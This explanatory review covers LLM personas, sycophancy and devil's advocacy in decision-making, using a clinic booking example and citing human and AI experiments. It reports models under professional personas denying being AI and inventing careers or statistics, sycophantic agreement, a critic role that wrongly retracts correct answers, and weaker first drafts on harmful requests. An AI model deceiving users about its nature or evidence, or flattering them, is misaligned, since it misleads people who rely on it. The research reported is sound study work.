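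Two answers to a request for Python code to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries show what greater depth can look like. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. When the prompt included "as a data scientist", the model addressed the shortage of septic patients in the data and explained how to show clinicians why the software had flagged someone. It also warned that the large volumes of fluid used to treat sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. That warning is a physician's concern, so the label may have made the model more thorough in general as well as directing it to a data scientist's concerns.

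This gives some support to the hypothesis that personas bring in considerations the user left out, but a depth score doesn't show which considerations appeared. To test this directly in the clinic example, a researcher could list the risks in advance, including data storage, system failures and patients without internet access, and then check which ones the security engineer and the ordinary assistant each raised. If the security engineer added two security risks but left out patients without internet access, the persona would have changed the model's focus without broadening it.

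In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, choosing a suitable role from a library of 38 raised the depth score from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The average across all measures rose from 4.38 to 4.40 on requests for advice and fell from 4.44 to 4.32 on requests for an explanation. The manager wants advice, so a role may help her, but the gain is tiny.

The loss in following instructions is larger and appeared in all eight models Ji and colleagues tested. A manager who asks an expert persona for three objections in under 100 words may well get an answer that doesn't meet those requirements. Hu and colleagues report the opposite, that expert personas help a model keep to a requested format, but they rely on a grader's overall score for each answer, which is a less direct test than Ji and colleagues' automatic check.

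### Whether it makes the model firmer is less clear

An expert persona might stick to an objection that a general assistant would drop. The little direct evidence so far is not promising, since a model given Buchan's honest expert persona agreed with users only slightly less than the same model did with no persona.

Kelley and Riedl (2026) address the question indirectly in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models a short profile of the user, covering age, education, income and personality, and compared the replies with those written without a profile. They did not assign the models a job title, but assumed that a model infers its role from the task, acting as an adviser when someone asks for advice and as a peer in a debate.

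For each question, a grader model compared a reply written with the user's profile to one written without it and picked the one that showed more of a given quality, so 50% means that the profile made no difference. On 250 requests for personal advice, it picked the personalised reply as more accepting of the user's framing only 26.8% of the time, so knowing the user apparently made the models more willing to question how she had described the problem. On 250 moral dilemmas in which the user was at fault, the figure was 50.9%. In debates on 100 topics, the grader picked the personalised reply as more open to the user's view 70.4% of the time. Personalised replies to the advice requests and dilemmas were also more emotionally validating and more hedged.

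Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes an adviser more independent and a peer less so. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because they used different measures for the two roles. In the debates, the grader was told to count words such as "might" and "perhaps" as signs of openness, and hedging also increased in the advice. Part of the apparent loss of independence in debates may therefore be a softer tone. The advice result also fits poorly with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a user profile raised inappropriate agreement.

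An adviser may also lose its independence when a user argues with it. In another test, Qwen 3 235B faced ten rounds of objections from a simulated user. Some conversations were debates. In others, the user wanted to do something that conflicted with a long-term goal, such as keeping to a budget. A profile alone didn't make the model give way significantly more often, but it did give way more often in both kinds of conversation when the user argued from personal experience. Kelley and Riedl classify the model's role in the conversations about goals as that of a peer, but the prompt described the model's purpose as helping a client reach a goal, which is what an adviser does.

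These results suggest asking the security engineer to advise on the plan rather than debate it, but they don't show that the words "security engineer" would help the model withstand the manager's objections. The manager could easily answer with her own experience, such as a previous clinic where online booking went smoothly.

If firmness means confidence, an expert label does affect it. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had three models, now well out of date, estimate how many of ten science questions they could answer, then answer them in a separate prompt. The models gave higher estimates when playing an expert than when playing a layman, but their accuracy was about the same.

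### An expert voice can lend authority to a weak claim

The persona may mislead the user if it makes the model sound surer without making it more accurate. Suppose the security engineer claims fifteen years of experience protecting clinics and says that one in five lost patient data within a year of moving bookings online. The manager might abandon a good plan because of an invented career and an unsourced statistic. The model would no longer be flattering her, but she would still be deciding on poor evidence.

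Models given a professional persona can invent a career to match. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models four questions about their expertise, such as how they had acquired it. With no role or a plain assistant role, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. With four professional personas, they did so in 36.2% of answers on average, ranging from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. In the neurosurgeon role, some models described their medical school and surgical residency.

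Diep's prompts encouraged this by giving the personas a human past. The neurosurgeon had 25 years of experience at top medical centres, while the financial adviser had helped hundreds of clients, so the difference in their disclosure rates may come from the wording rather than the profession. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon, adding the instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%.

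Invented evidence is a subtler problem than an invented career, because a user may not think to question it. Ji and colleagues examined 321 ungrounded claims that the largest Qwen model made in its roles, and found that about a third were statistics and a quarter were named people, organisations or other entities. The persona itself added few of these. Grounding fell by at most 2.5 points in any model, and the fall disappeared after they controlled for length. The persona seems to add unsupported claims by making answers longer and more detailed.

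Users may struggle to judge an expert persona's answers. Diep cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative style increased trust, and a warning about possible inaccuracies didn't reduce it. Even specialists can find such answers hard to judge. Abdullahi and colleagues showed three clinicians pairs of replies for which three grader models had all agreed on which persona did better. The clinicians reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements of the reasoning. A clinic manager would probably find it even harder to judge a security engineer's argument.

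The simplest precaution is to leave out the expert's biography. A prompt such as "Review this plan for security risks" focuses the model on the same subject without giving it fifteen years of invented experience. The user can also ask the persona to separate what is in the plan from its own assumptions.

### What gives the persona real content

When one model plays both a security engineer and an assistant, both have the same knowledge. The expert has more knowledge than the assistant only if it has a source of information that the assistant lacks.

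Documents are the easiest to supply. If the booking company's contract is in its context, the persona can point out that the data storage clause allows copies to be kept abroad, and the manager can look the clause up. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues' retrieval system searched a library for the best role description, not for documents on the subject, so it could improve the choice of expert but couldn't give the expert new facts.

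Data can make a persona's general worry specific. If the clinic's records show that 240 of last week's 400 bookings came by phone, the persona can say that the plan would remove the method used for 60% of bookings, instead of warning that some patients prefer to call. Tools let the persona obtain evidence itself, such as by querying those records or testing whether the booking page works with a screen reader. In each case the user can check the persona's claim against the evidence, and she still needs to, because a model can misread a contract or run the wrong query.

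Another option is to switch to a model trained on specialist material. That can add knowledge that no prompt could, but the role still needs to be chosen carefully. In Abdullahi and colleagues' experiment, a one-sentence persona made five medical models better at one kind of case and worse at another. Adding "bold" or "cautious" to the physician's description didn't give reliable control either. The cautious physician sent more patients to emergency care than the bold one in some models and fewer in others.

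A persona can damage recall, so it also makes sense to ask factual questions without one. Hu and colleagues built a system that turns the expert behaviour off for requests where it doesn't help, and report that it preserved accuracy on knowledge questions. The manager can do something similar by hand. She could ask the ordinary model what the law requires for patient data, check the answer against the official guidance, and then give the guidance and the plan to the security engineer persona to criticise.

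## Does an appointed devil's advocate improve a decision?

A devil's advocate is easier to set up than a security engineer persona because the manager doesn't need to know in advance which specialist or patient to ask for. Steering a model toward this role can make it agree less, but people who listen to an appointed opponent may not make better decisions. Researchers studied this question in human groups long before language models existed.

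The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), suspects that it led to closer scrutiny of the evidence. Hitchens, unlike an appointed advocate, believed what he argued, and Nemeth also describes her own experiments testing whether that matters.

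### Building opposition into a decision

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticises a proposal and the rest of the group has to answer. In dialectical inquiry, the opponents build a rival plan from contrary assumptions, and the group then debates both. At the clinic, a devil's advocate might attack the claim that patients can book online. In a dialectical inquiry, the opponents would assume that many patients can't and might propose hiring a second receptionist instead. Cosier calls the rival plan the fundamental difference between the methods, and suggests that criticism alone might bring the same benefits.

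Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking in a 1986 laboratory experiment on business strategy. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

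*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its own members. Groups that used either form of opposition did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, add that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had both outperformed unopposed expert advice. That comparison is the closest to the clinic manager's situation, because a default assistant also gives her one recommendation that nobody disputes.

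It is less clear which of the two methods is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, reversing the 1986 result, but the groups took longer to finish. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and managers played a business simulation, and dialectical inquiry did better on both long-term planning and satisfaction. A manager could reasonably choose on practical grounds. Devil's advocacy needs only her plan, while dialectical inquiry takes more preparation but gives her an alternative if her plan fails.

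### The same arguments work better from someone who believes them

Most experiments that favour devil's advocacy compare it with no opposition. Nemeth instead compared it with authentic dissent, keeping the arguments identical so that only the speaker's apparent motive differed.

In her first experiment, which began in 1998, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, choosing among eight ranges from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had programmed all the messages participants received. Each participant saw two others agree with her, while the fourth member either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was giving a real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked that person to play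 devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers separated original thoughts from paraphrases of what others had said, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced an authentic dissenter had the most original thoughts, and these covered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts that supported their initial position, and Nemeth concludes that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right.

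She describes a comparison between the devil's advocate and the authentic dissenter. To show that an advocate entrenches people's views, one would also need to compare the groups that had an advocate with those that had no dissenter, whose members may have defended their position just as much. The experiment is better evidence that an advocate fails to produce balanced thinking than that it makes thinking worse.

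*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether an advocate who believes her own case does better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed the same scripted dissent in every condition. She was presented as either an authentic dissenter or a devil's advocate. In the three devil's advocate conditions, the group knew that she agreed with what she was arguing, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know her opinion. Participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

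Only the authentic dissenter led people to propose more solutions, and their solutions were also more creative by a measure that combined quantity and quality. The effects of the three kinds of advocate did not differ significantly. This is surprising because one advocate differed from the authentic dissenter only in having been asked to play the part. She held the same opinion, the group knew it, and she used the same words.

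Both experiments measure how people think rather than whether they decide well. A longer list of solutions is useful only if the group then picks a good one. The older studies rated the quality of recommendations, so a devil's advocate may improve a plan without making anyone think more broadly.

### Disagreement that was there from the start

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared the effects of genuine dissent with those of contrived dissent in the form of devil's advocacy. They asked 201 employees and managers for their individual preferences, then put them in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

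They measured bias in the search for further information. If the clinic's managers asked for six articles that supported online booking and two that criticised it, they would be favouring their own side by four articles. Genuine disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did. Confidence appeared to explain part of the effect, presumably because people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to read the case against it.

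This result reflects more than sincerity, because members who really disagree may also know different things and come up with different arguments, whereas Nemeth's scripts held the arguments constant. Together, the studies suggest that genuine dissenters have an advantage over an appointed devil's advocate both in what they contribute and in how others receive it.

Appointing an advocate may still be worthwhile where some disagreement already exists. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions to see whether the groups would keep investing in a losing choice. Groups were less inclined to do so when their members had differing preferences and they also used a devil's advocate. One explanation is that the procedure gave members who already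 had doubts an opening to voice them, which it could not do in a group that agreed completely.

### Why people discount an appointed opponent

The advocate may not try very hard. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, points out that advocates have little to gain from challenging the consensus zealously and often fail to do so. A language model should have less trouble with this, because it has no colleagues to offend and a developer can instruct it to keep arguing.

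But Nemeth's advocates and dissenters used the same script, so lack of effort can't explain her results. The difference must have come from how the audience interpreted the words. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade her to change her mind. A real dissenter also takes a social risk by speaking, which shows conviction, and her persistence makes the others consider that they may be wrong. An appointed advocate takes less risk, since everyone knows she is doing what she was told.

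This matters for a model playing devil's advocate because a better prompt can improve its arguments without changing how people interpret them. The clinic manager may even feel that her plan has survived a challenge that she never took seriously.

Even an appointed advocate risks ostracism when challenging powerful members of the group, according to *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. Giving the role to a model avoids that risk, but the group may find a model easier to ignore.

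### Model-powered advocates in human groups

In 2024, Chiang, Lu and colleagues built one of the first devil's advocates powered by a language model. They had earlier found that groups could rely too much on AI advice (recounted in Lee, Kim and colleagues, *Amplifying Minority Voices*, 2025). The advocate challenged either an AI system's recommendation or the group's majority opinion. Challenging the AI's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to follow it, and people generally felt that the advocate added little to their workload.

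*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI devil's advocate meant to help people who are afraid to disagree. The study divided 48 participants in South Korea into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received part of the payment. In 20-minute text chats, each group chose a contractor in one task and an employee to promote in the other. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. Each group did one task without AI and the other with GPT-4o, which posted a gentle counterargument about every eight messages.

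Participants were more satisfied with both the outcome and the process when the AI was in the chat. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 overall and from 4.08 to 4.96 among juniors. Workload did not change significantly (3.93 to 4.12). Juniors did not feel significantly safer speaking up, and they still felt far less safe than seniors.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* extends the experiment to 96 people in 24 groups. Half the groups had the same kind of AI advocate. In the other half, the junior could also send the advocate private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors knew that an AI was taking part but not that it might be passing on the junior's views. The table shows the juniors' average ratings out of 7 and how much they typed.

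| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The counterarguments column probably isn't an independent replication of the 2025 result. In both papers, the juniors' psychological safety has a mean of 4.08 and a standard deviation of 2.15, and the scores for outcome quality also match. The evidence that an AI advocate makes juniors more satisfied therefore seems to come from only 12 juniors. If the data are shared, the table also doesn't show that these juniors' psychological safety rose slightly, from 3.67 without AI to 4.08 with it.

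Lee and colleagues had the AI relay juniors' messages to protect them by letting them disagree without revealing themselves, but the juniors felt less safe and more marginalised, and reported greater mental demand and time pressure. They had to decide what to tell the AI while following the discussion, then wait for its next turn. Some then watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

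A persona presents a model's words as a person's view. The relay did the reverse by presenting the junior's view as a model's words, so the seniors couldn't tell that the dissent was authentic. This fits Nemeth's finding that an argument's effect depends on what listeners believe about its source, although the experiment did not compare the same message with and without the junior's name.

The advocate also seems to have had little influence on the decisions. Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, and the researchers say counterarguments left final decisions largely unchanged. Neither task had a correct answer, so this doesn't mean the groups chose badly. But a procedure that makes people happier with the same decision may improve only how they feel about it. One junior said that if the outcome was going to be the same, it would be better to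 decide without the AI.

### A task with a correct answer

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about the quality of decisions. The researchers recruited 414 people online and put them in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional. Every member saw the same four attributes, plus two that nobody else in the group saw. The best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes, but each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew.

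A third of the groups had no help. In another third, GPT-5 posted messages to the whole group, and in the rest it wrote to each member privately. After each new message, the model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It then did whichever scored highest, provided the score was above 70 out of 100. As devil's advocate, it named the group's current favourite and gave strong reasons for a rival. Under Cosier's distinction, this resembles dialectical inquiry because the model argued for an alternative. The model had no information about the candidates' ratings except what members said.

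| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose correctly | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Participants who saw a devil's advocate message | – | 56% | 76% |
| Participants who saw a summary | – | 98% | 100% |

The AI raised the share of correct decisions by 24 percentage points. Neither workload nor participants' ratings of how well the discussion had gone differed significantly between conditions. People liked the AI more when it wrote to the whole group. Some who received private messages disliked not knowing what the others were seeing.

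However, no group had the devil's advocate alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from it. The summaries may well have caused most of it. The model was prompted to list how many exceptional ratings each candidate had, and the candidate with the most was by definition the right choice. Once members had shared enough facts, a good summary therefore nearly gave them the answer.

The scoring also favoured agreement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with AI were far more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last dissenting member rather than from the devil's advocate's job of questioning a premature consensus.

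Unlike the clinic manager, the group members also started with information that favoured different candidates, so they already had grounds for real disagreement when the advocate joined the discussion. Greitemeyer and colleagues found devil's advocacy useful under similar conditions. Córdova and colleagues note that the task would be harder if all the members began by favouring the same wrong candidate. A manager who consults a model alone about her own plan is closer to that harder case, and there is also no hidden fact that would settle her decision.

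### Is a persona with an interest closer to authentic dissent?

A patient persona who can't book online has a reason to oppose the clinic's plan, whereas a bare devil's advocate is only instructed to oppose it. The patient therefore seems likely to work more like an authentic dissenter, but this is an inference, because none of these experiments compares the two.

One argument in its favour is that the patient's objection can carry information. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that her plan would shut some patients out. If a patient persona objects to 80% of plans that would do so and 20% of plans that wouldn't, its objection should raise her estimate to

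(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If a devil's advocate objects to every plan, the estimate stays at 50%. Its reasons may still be good, but she learns nothing from the objection itself. The persona has this advantage only if it objects selectively.

The manager can also win over a persona that has an interest. If she agrees to keep the phone line, the patient can withdraw the objection, whereas a devil's advocate has to find another. This partly answers Nemeth's point that there is no use trying to persuade someone who is playing a part, because the manager would be changing the plan to meet a need instead of trying to win an argument.

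The strongest evidence against the inference is Nemeth's finding about an advocate who believed her own case. The group knew she held that opinion, yet her arguments lost the benefits of authentic dissent once someone had asked her to make them. A simulated patient's dissent is even less authentic, because the manager knows that the patient has no real stake in the decision. Adding an interest to the prompt may make the persona's objections more relevant without making the manager take them more seriously.

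The book extract in Business Standard recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge or perspectives instead of appointing formal dissenters. This supports using specific roles, but the recommendation concerns people who know different things, and personas of a single model usually draw on the same knowledge.

An experiment could settle much of this by showing managers the same written objection but telling some that it came from a devil's advocate, others that it came from a simulated patient, and others that it came from a real patient. The researchers could record how many arguments each manager considered on both sides and whether she changed the plan. They would also need to include plans to which the objection doesn't apply, since a label that made managers give in to every objection would not improve their decisions.

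## How are stakeholder personas chosen, written and questioned?

Whether a simulated patient objects selectively depends partly on how the clinic manager sets it up. A reasonable procedure is to list the people the decision affects, choose personas whose interests conflict, write a brief for each, collect their answers, and combine them without hiding disagreements. Researchers have tested some of the choices involved, but none of the studies below tests the whole procedure.

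### Listing the people and choosing among them

The list should cover who gains from the decision, who loses, who has to carry it out and who has to live with the result. At the clinic, online booking would help patients who hate waiting on hold and hurt patients without internet access. The receptionists would carry out the plan, and the doctors would live with whatever appointments patients book for themselves. Receptionists and doctors may not feel strongly about online booking, but they are likely to know where it would go wrong.

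The manager could write the list herself. However, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif et al., 2026), a review of interfaces that show several personas at once, warns that users may invite only the disagreement they find comfortable. She might choose a patient who forgets passwords over one who would have to leave the clinic. A model can suggest people she has forgotten, but then the system's designers influence who counts as a stakeholder. The review cites no experiment that compares the two approaches. A sensible compromise, also untested, is to have the model propose a list from the plan alone, and to let the manager add anyone but remove people only for a stated reason.

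The next step is to look for conflicts between the personas. Two patients who both want to keep the phone line add little to each other, even if one is 30 and the other 80. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that personas with the same core values can reinforce the user's bias, while personas with nothing in common leave her unable to weigh the trade-offs. One way to find conflicts is to ask what each persona wants that would burden another. For example, a patient who wants someone to answer the phone all day is asking for the receptionist's time.

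The list can also help the manager decide which real people to consult. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), simulated stakeholders identify the risks of chatbot companions. The paper recommends using simulated stakeholders only to give people ideas before an assessment, never in place of real participants.

### What goes into a brief

The label "a sceptical patient" tells the model to sound doubtful but not what to doubt or why. The model has to invent the reasons, and nothing the manager offers will clearly settle them. A fuller brief gives the persona:

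- a position, meaning its relation to the decision and its current view of it;
- a stake, or what it would gain or lose;
- some knowledge, with its limits;
- something it would refuse;
- something that would change its mind.

The stake gives the persona a reason to object. The limits on its knowledge should discourage a patient from making claims about data law, or a specialist from inventing statistics about patients. The refusal gives it a position to defend when the manager argues back. The last item lets it concede when she has met its concern, which should reduce over-correction. But whoever writes the brief can decide the outcome in advance. If the manager writes that the patient would accept a phone line open for one hour a week, the patient will probably accept it.

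The evidence supports giving a persona a specific role, but not a long biography. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) had seven models answer 100 open-ended questions as 20 different people and measured how much the opinions differed in meaning. On most models, one sentence stating the person's occupation produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced variety in three of the seven, and expanding the description to a 150-word life story helped only a little more. Personality descriptions such as "analytical and cautious" had about 37% of the effect of an occupation, which suggests that describing a persona as "sceptical" adds less variety than making it "a patient". Telling the models to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

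Yao measured how varied the opinions were, not whether they would help anyone make a decision. The same 20 people answered every question, so their descriptions couldn't include what each person stood to gain or lose from a particular plan, or what would change their mind about it. The five-part brief is therefore practical advice that these results neither confirm nor contradict.

### One call or several

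Having one model write every role in a single reply takes little compute and lets later roles avoid repeating earlier ones, but the roles also influence one another. Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues tested this approach in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*. Each of six models answered as a helpful assistant and then, in the same reply, acted as a critic who could revise the answer. The critic used ideas from law, ethics or psychology, or simply reflected on the answer.

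The psychological critic, whose prompt called for scepticism, raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B by 6.1 percentage points on questions about common misconceptions but lowered it by the same amount on questions about social stereotypes. On the stereotype questions, it corrected 59 wrong answers but made 126 right ones wrong, changing 122 of them to "cannot be determined". In one question, an unemployed person lived near an engineer at a technology company, and the model had to say which of them worked as a developer. The model correctly chose the engineer, then withdrew the answer because not every engineer is a developer. A critic of the clinic plan could likewise over-correct by treating every reasonable inference as unproven.

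The critic's role also seems to have affected the assistant's first draft. On harmful requests, DeepSeek-V3's first drafts complied 73% of the time when the prompt described an ethical critic and 32% when it described simple reflection. After revision, those rates fell to 9% and 26%. The ethical critic still led to safer final answers, but part of its apparent improvement came from less safe first drafts, perhaps because the assistant relied on the critic to refuse.

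Separate calls prevent this, but they require one call per persona and another to combine the answers, and several personas may raise the same objection. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which several agents in discussion produced more original ideas than one agent cycling through the personas. But those agents could read one another's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that separate contexts caused the improvement. Discussion can also make personas less independent, which is a reason to collect their first answers separately.

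### Showing or withholding the user's opinion

Withholding the manager's opinion is more reliable than telling the model to disregard it, because the persona then has nothing to defer to. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such instructions on conflicts in which the user was one of the parties. Qwen 2.5 7B sided overwhelmingly with the user whatever the instruction. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user under most instructions, but became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic.

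Other information about the user can also increase sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to agree more when they had any context about the user, so the manager should also leave out her chat history and any stored profile. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' views of the same content when it was presented alone and when it came from the user. Adding information about the user's emotional state increased Gemini's sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The manager should therefore tell the personas that callers wait eleven minutes on average, but leave out how miserable the phones have made her this month.

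If a user withholds her views, a persona may object to something she has already dealt with. She can make this less likely by stating her reasons in the plan as neutral facts. After the first answers, she can show the personas her reply and see which objections they still raise.

### Asking follow-up questions

*She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (2025) distinguishes written personas, which designers read, from simulated ones, which they can talk to. A conversation lets the manager ask the simulated patient what it has assumed and what would make it withdraw its objection. She can also submit a version of the plan that keeps the phone line and check that the patient withdraws the objection.

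Long conversations can weaken a persona. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which models drifted noticeably from their instructions within about eight turns. It may be safer to ask each important question in a new conversation that begins with the brief.

### Combining the answers

A summary of the majority view is short and easy to act on, but it can hide the most important objection. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising opinions from a collection of 3,000 on ten social questions, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. A majority also means little in a panel of personas. If the manager had chosen three patients and one receptionist instead of three receptionists and one patient, the majority might have changed even though nothing at the clinic had.

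A list of unresolved objections keeps the minority view, but it is longer and leaves the manager to decide which objections matter. *StreetDesignAI* (2026), which presents a tool that has personas evaluate cycling infrastructure, argues that a variety of views isn't enough unless the user can find and negotiate the conflicts between them. A list should therefore show who disagrees with whom and what would settle each disagreement.

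*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes summaries that suggest a consensus where none exists. It addresses this by first combining the opinions in a structured form, then using the language model only to write up the result. This made weaker models about as good as stronger ones at representing disagreement. The manager could try a simple version by putting each persona's objection and conditions in a table before asking for a summary, though the paper doesn't test this.

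### The clinic panel: an illustration

The following briefs and answers are invented to illustrate the procedure. Each persona receives the plan and last week's booking figures, but not the manager's opinion. The data-security specialist also receives the booking company's contract.

| Persona | Position and stake | Knowledge and limits | Would refuse | Would change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
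| Patient without a smartphone | Opposes the plan; has no internet at home and needs monthly check-ups | Knows how she books; doesn't know the clinic's costs | Relying on a relative to book | A phone line open every morning |
| Receptionist | Wants fewer calls; would have to deal with booking problems | Knows what callers ask; hasn't seen the budget or contract | Covering phones and online problems alone | A second person at busy times |
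| Data-security specialist | Has no view on phones; would have to deal with a data leak | Knows the contract; doesn't know patients' habits | Launching with unclear data storage | A written agreement on where data is kept |
| Devil's advocate | Opposes the plan by appointment; has no stake | Knows only the plan | Endorsing the plan | Nothing |

The patient says that if the phone line closes she will have to travel to the clinic to book, and will probably skip some check-ups. The receptionist expects more calls in the first few weeks from people who can't log in. She also says that she sends callers with chest pain to emergency care, which a booking page won't do unless someone designs it to. The specialist notes that the contract lets the company keep copies of patient data abroad. The devil's advocate argues that the phones may be busy because there are too few appointments, in which case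 online booking will only fill those appointments faster.

A majority summary might say that the panel broadly accepts online booking but has concerns about the timing. That would lose the patient's refusal and the devil's advocate's alternative explanation. A better final answer to the manager would be:

> I would introduce online booking but keep the phone line open every morning. Before launch, the company should agree in writing where it will keep patient data, and the first screen should direct people with urgent symptoms to emergency care. The patient needs the morning line, but the receptionist can't cover it alone while also fixing online problems, so you will have to find her some help or accept longer waits. Before you sign, I would count how many callers last week couldn't get an appointment at all. If there were many, online booking won't solve your main problem.

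This answer supports part of the plan, so the panel hasn't opposed the plan just for the sake of it. The manager still has to find out whether real patients would be satisfied with a morning line, because the simulated patient's satisfaction was only an assumption in the brief.

### The Empty Chair

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) adapts a therapy technique, in which an empty chair represents an absent person, for group discussions. Fulay and Roy built their tool after watching students struggle to play assigned roles convincingly. It transcribes a discussion and has GPT-4o invent three people whose perspectives are missing. The prompt asks for each person's background, beliefs, income, profession and politics, and requires at least one person with little interest in the topic. A second prompt has the chosen persona say what it agrees with, disagrees with and thinks the group has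 missed, without being "overly polite or positive". A third prompt generates a question from the persona's perspective.

Fulay and Roy tried the tool at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their university more sustainable. In a one-hour session, groups of four or five drafted questions for an expert panel. After half an hour, facilitators introduced the tool, and each group chose a persona to explore. Many of the personas were small-business owners or university facilities staff.

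The students rated it highly, with averages of 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness on what appears to be a seven-point scale. Two groups adapted a persona's question about the effect on small businesses. However, the groups rejected most of the generated questions, and some students found them too general. The prompt's instruction to keep questions "relatively general" is probably part of the reason.

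Students also differed on biographies. One said that a persona's background made it seem like a real person with a real problem. Another preferred that the tool just raise missing points, and feared that it could become a poor substitute for inviting people with different views. Students sometimes rejected personas that seemed too self-interested, so giving a persona a stake can make its objection easier to understand but also easier to dismiss.

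The students' average self-reported empathy for people with different views on sustainability also rose, from 5.47 before the assembly to 6.11 after the session. They had taken part in other discussions in between, so Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the tool. Fulay and Roy had no control group, didn't compare the tool with ordinary role-play or a plain request for missing points, and didn't ask real business owners or facilities staff whether the personas represented them well. The small group of students, who were already interested in sustainability, found the personas thought-provoking, but the trial doesn't show that they made better decisions.

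The tool also handles context differently from the approach suggested for the manager. Its personas receive the whole discussion, including everyone's opinions, because otherwise they couldn't identify what was missing. This makes their objections more relevant but gives the model a group to defer to. Fulay and Roy did not test whether the model deferred to it.

### EthosAgents

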